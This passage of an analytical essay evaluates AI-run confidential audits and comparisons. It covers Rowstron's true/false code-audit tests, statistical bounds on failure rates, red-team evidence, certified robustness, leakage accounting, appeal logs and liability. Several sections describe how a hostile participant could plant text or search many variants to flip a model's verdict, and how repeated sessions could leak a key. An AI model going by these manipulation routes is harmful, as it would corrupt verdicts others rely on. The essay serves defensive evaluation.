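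In *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025), software turns the text of a contract into code before any dispute arises, and both parties sign the code. One of the paper's examples is a rental deposit. An independent evaluator later supplies measurements, and the code runs on them in a TEE to produce a compliance ratio r between 0 and 1. If the contract is worth v, one party receives v × r and the other v × (1 − r). A zero-knowledge proof ties the payment to the signed contract without revealing its terms. But the payment is only as fair as the measurements, and somebody still has to decide whether a scratched floor counts as damage.

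### Auditing code with true-or-false questions

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a system similar to the regulator's audit. An auditing model reads private code and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. A second model works for the outside party and never sees the code. It breaks a broad question into small ones and draws a conclusion from the answers.

Rowstron tested this on the code of 21 published research projects, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the auditor. The model ran on its ordinary cloud service and the TEE was only emulated, so the test assessed the quality of the verdicts but not the security of the data.

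In one test, the outside party received a randomly chosen paper from a different project. The system correctly reported in all 21 cases that the code didn't implement the paper. This is encouraging, but a paper about a different system is easy to recognise, and a dishonest company would submit code that almost complies.

The other results are less reassuring. Three questions concerned only the code, so changing the paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. One of these questions was whether the code implements its cryptography correctly, which is close to what a regulator would ask about passwords. The answer changed for 8 of the 21 projects, and for 5 of those it switched between yes and no. Rowstron considers the changed verdicts borderline. But the system also judged one project's code complete, although a coding tool with full access found no working logic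 in its source files.

### What a clean test proves

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The system made no mistakes on Rowstron's 21 wrong papers, but with so few papers tested, it could still approve about 14 per cent of wrong papers, or one in seven.

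| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

By this measure, the 100-record tests of Duddu and He's prototype could not have supported a claim of a rate below 3 per cent. Preparing larger tests is harder than running them. Rowstron's audits took 56 minutes on average, so a hundred machines could run 30,000 of them in 12 days, but someone would first have to prepare 30,000 cases with known answers. The cases would also have to differ in substance, because a thousand rewordings of the same thirty plans provide little more evidence than the thirty plans.

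Even 30,000 trials without a failure are little evidence that the system would withstand an attacker. The bound applies to the average case in the test, but a hostile participant looks for the worst one. Suppose one in a million variants of a planted passage reverses the verdict. A test of 30,000 random variants has a 97 per cent chance of finding none. A company that tries a million variants on its own copy of the model has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a guided search would have a better chance.

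### Red teams, certificates and proofs

Evidence that the system resists attack has to come from people who attack it and adapt as they go. The 3/n rule still applies, with n as the number of teams. If 30 independent teams fail, up to 10 per cent of similar teams might still succeed. A buyer should ask how long each team had, whether it had the model's weights and the full design, and whether it earned more by succeeding. The result also becomes weaker evidence over time because the tools for attacking models keep improving.

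Certified robustness gives a firmer guarantee, a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In a simple version, software splits a record into 21 parts, the model judges each part separately, and the majority decides. If the model judges 15 parts safe and 6 risky, an attacker who rewrites any four parts can't reverse the result, whatever the new text says, because the vote would still be at least 11 to 10 for "safe".

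Such a certificate works only if most of the text is honest, but Alice writes her entire plan, so there is no honest original to measure her changes against. Certificates are better suited to authenticated records, such as a purchase history to which an attacker can add only a few entries. Splitting the record also prevents the model from noticing anything that spans several parts.

Formal proofs can cover the ordinary code around the model. An information-flow proof for the overlap program would show that if two rival lists b and b′ have the same overlap with a, the program releases the same output:

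overlap(a, b) = overlap(a, b′) ⇒ output(a, b) = output(a, b′)

For a TCME, the filter, the query counter and the clock that releases answers matter more. A proof about these components could show that k answers never carry more than k × log₂|Y| bits, where |Y| is the number of permitted outputs, even if an attacker completely controls the model. No similar proof can show that the verdict is right, because nobody has specified what "riskier" means.

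Proofs of this kind are feasible only for small programs. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines, needed roughly 20 person-years for their original correctness proof. A filter and a counter could be much shorter than the kernel, but the software that runs a graphics chip is far longer. Automated tools may reduce the work. *SMT-Boosted Security Types and Correctness for Low-Level MPC* (2026) applies such tools to multi-party computation code, an approach that would suit programs like the overlap count.

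### A benchmark with hostile participants

No public benchmark seems to measure correctness, leakage and manipulation together. Duddu and He set six requirements for their prototype: effectiveness, confidentiality, usefulness on other tasks, verifiability, efficiency and scalability. Their threat model includes participants who attack correctness, but the six requirements don't include resistance to manipulation of the answer.

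Separate tests make lopsided systems look good. A model that always answers "no clear difference" leaks nothing and can't be manipulated, but it is useless. A shared benchmark would need honest submissions, hostile versions of the same submissions and the right answer for each case. It could then report three scores:

- **Correctness:** how often the verdict is right on honest submissions, with separate figures for false accusations and missed violations.
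- **Leakage:** how much better an attacker can guess a private fact from the released answer than from the right answer alone.
- **Manipulation:** how much a hostile submission raises the chance of the verdict its author wants.

The scores should stay separate, because good accuracy doesn't compensate a participant whose secrets leak.

The leakage score also needs labels for what is private. Software can mark names and dates, but only someone who knows the business can say that a profit margin is secret from a competitor but not from an auditor. These experts will sometimes disagree, and the benchmark should record their disagreement instead of forcing a single label.

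Paired documents would avoid some of the labelling. Testers could write two versions of Bob's plan, one of which mentions a merger that experts agree doesn't affect the plan's risk. If the verdicts on the two versions differ more often than chance would explain, they leak information about the merger.

### Keeping accounts and hearing appeals

Rowstron's system allows 40 questions per session, each with four possible answers, so a session can reveal at most 80 bits. He concludes that a 256-bit key can't be extracted. That is true of one session, but four sessions could reveal the whole key unless the limit applies to the data across all sessions.

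Google's system shows how a machine can keep such an account through resets. A key service running in TEEs stores the decryption keys and the record of past uses in the same database. A program may have to record a use before the service releases its result. If the operator wipes the record to start again, the keys are lost too and nobody can read the data. But the account covers only one service, so if Bob sends the same plan to two, he has to add up the leakage himself.

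A stateless environment deletes the evidence that an appeal would need. Rowstron's system keeps an encrypted log of the questions, the files the model read and its reasoning. Each entry is chained to the one before, so any later change to the log can be detected. If the company planted instructions in its code, they remain in the signed log. Both sides hold a copy, but only the company can decrypt it.

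If only the company holds the key to the log, it can show the log to a court when it is falsely accused. This helps the regulator much less, since a company that cheated has no reason to hand over the key. The two sides could instead split the key among the company, the regulator and an arbitrator, so that any two of them can open the log. When Alice and Bob compare plans, the log contains both plans, so only the arbitrator should read it.

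The drawback is that a copy of the secrets survives, and the participants have to trust the arbitrator to destroy it on an agreed date. The arbitrator should also review a random sample of NO verdicts, because no company will appeal against one.

### Who runs it and who pays

Shumailov and colleagues note that there is no established standard for who runs a TCME. They suggest a neutral host and a clear agreement on data handling, access and conflicts. The agreement would also have to cover losses. If Bob's merger becomes public a week after a run, the leak could have come from the model's answer, a tampered chip, the host's staff or one of Bob's own employees, and he probably can't find out which because the environment has erased everything.

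A contract could make the host pay damages for certain leaks unless it can show it wasn't at fault. It could also make participants pay damages if text they planted changed the verdict. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise, so the host would have to accept that risk or insure against it. If no insurer will cover the risk at a reasonable price, Bob should take that seriously.

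A buyer or regulator could ask for the following evidence before signing.

| Possible failure | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | Rates for each kind of error, measured with the exact prompt, weights and software |
| Verdicts that change between runs | Repeated runs on close cases, with the submissions in both orders |
| Leaks through the answer | A list of everything a participant can observe, including errors and timing, and the bits it can carry |
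| Leaks through repeated questions | A count attached to the data that survives every reset |
| Planted instructions | A report by paid attackers who had the weights and the full design |
| Tampered or impersonated hardware | Proof of the machine's location, a reproducible build and cover for physical attacks |
| Hidden triggers in the weights | The origin of the weights and any add-ons, and the results of a scan |
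| Mistakes nobody can correct | A named arbitrator, a sealed log and a date for its destruction |

### Which uses could come first

A bad answer could do much more harm in some of the TCME proposal's four applications than in others. The table lists them from most to least potential harm, and the order is partly a matter of judgement.

| Application | Harm from a wrong answer | Harm from a leak |
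|---|---|---|
| Checking private code for attestation | Many users trust an unsafe service with their secrets | A company loses valuable code |
| Regulator's audit | Customers' passwords stay exposed, or an innocent firm comes under suspicion | Attackers learn where a firm is weak |
| Landlord's damage check | An unnecessary visit, or a late repair | The landlord learns what tenants do all day |
| Research groups comparing projects | Duplicated work, or an unnecessary phone call | A rival learns of an unpublished idea |

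Checking private code for attestation should come last, because the code's author has the most to gain from fooling the model and users would act on the answer without further checks. The environment would need to block the code's access to the network and disk, so that safety doesn't depend on the model's verdict.

In the regulator's audit, a program should search for plain-text passwords, and a model should only help decide which firms to inspect. The regulator would also need to test the audit on code written by people trying to cheat it, and would need a way to confirm that the firm runs the code it submitted.

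The landlord would need a model tested on footage of real damage and an agreement that a YES from the model leads only to a joint visit. A single check at the end of the lease would reveal much less than daily checks.

The research groups could start soonest, because a wrong answer would leave them in about the same position as today. They would have to agree on what counts as competing and submit project lists with verifiable dates, so that nobody can invent a project to find out what a rival is doing. They would also need a strict limit on the number of comparisons. If the answer is YES, the senior researchers can call each other, as they do now.
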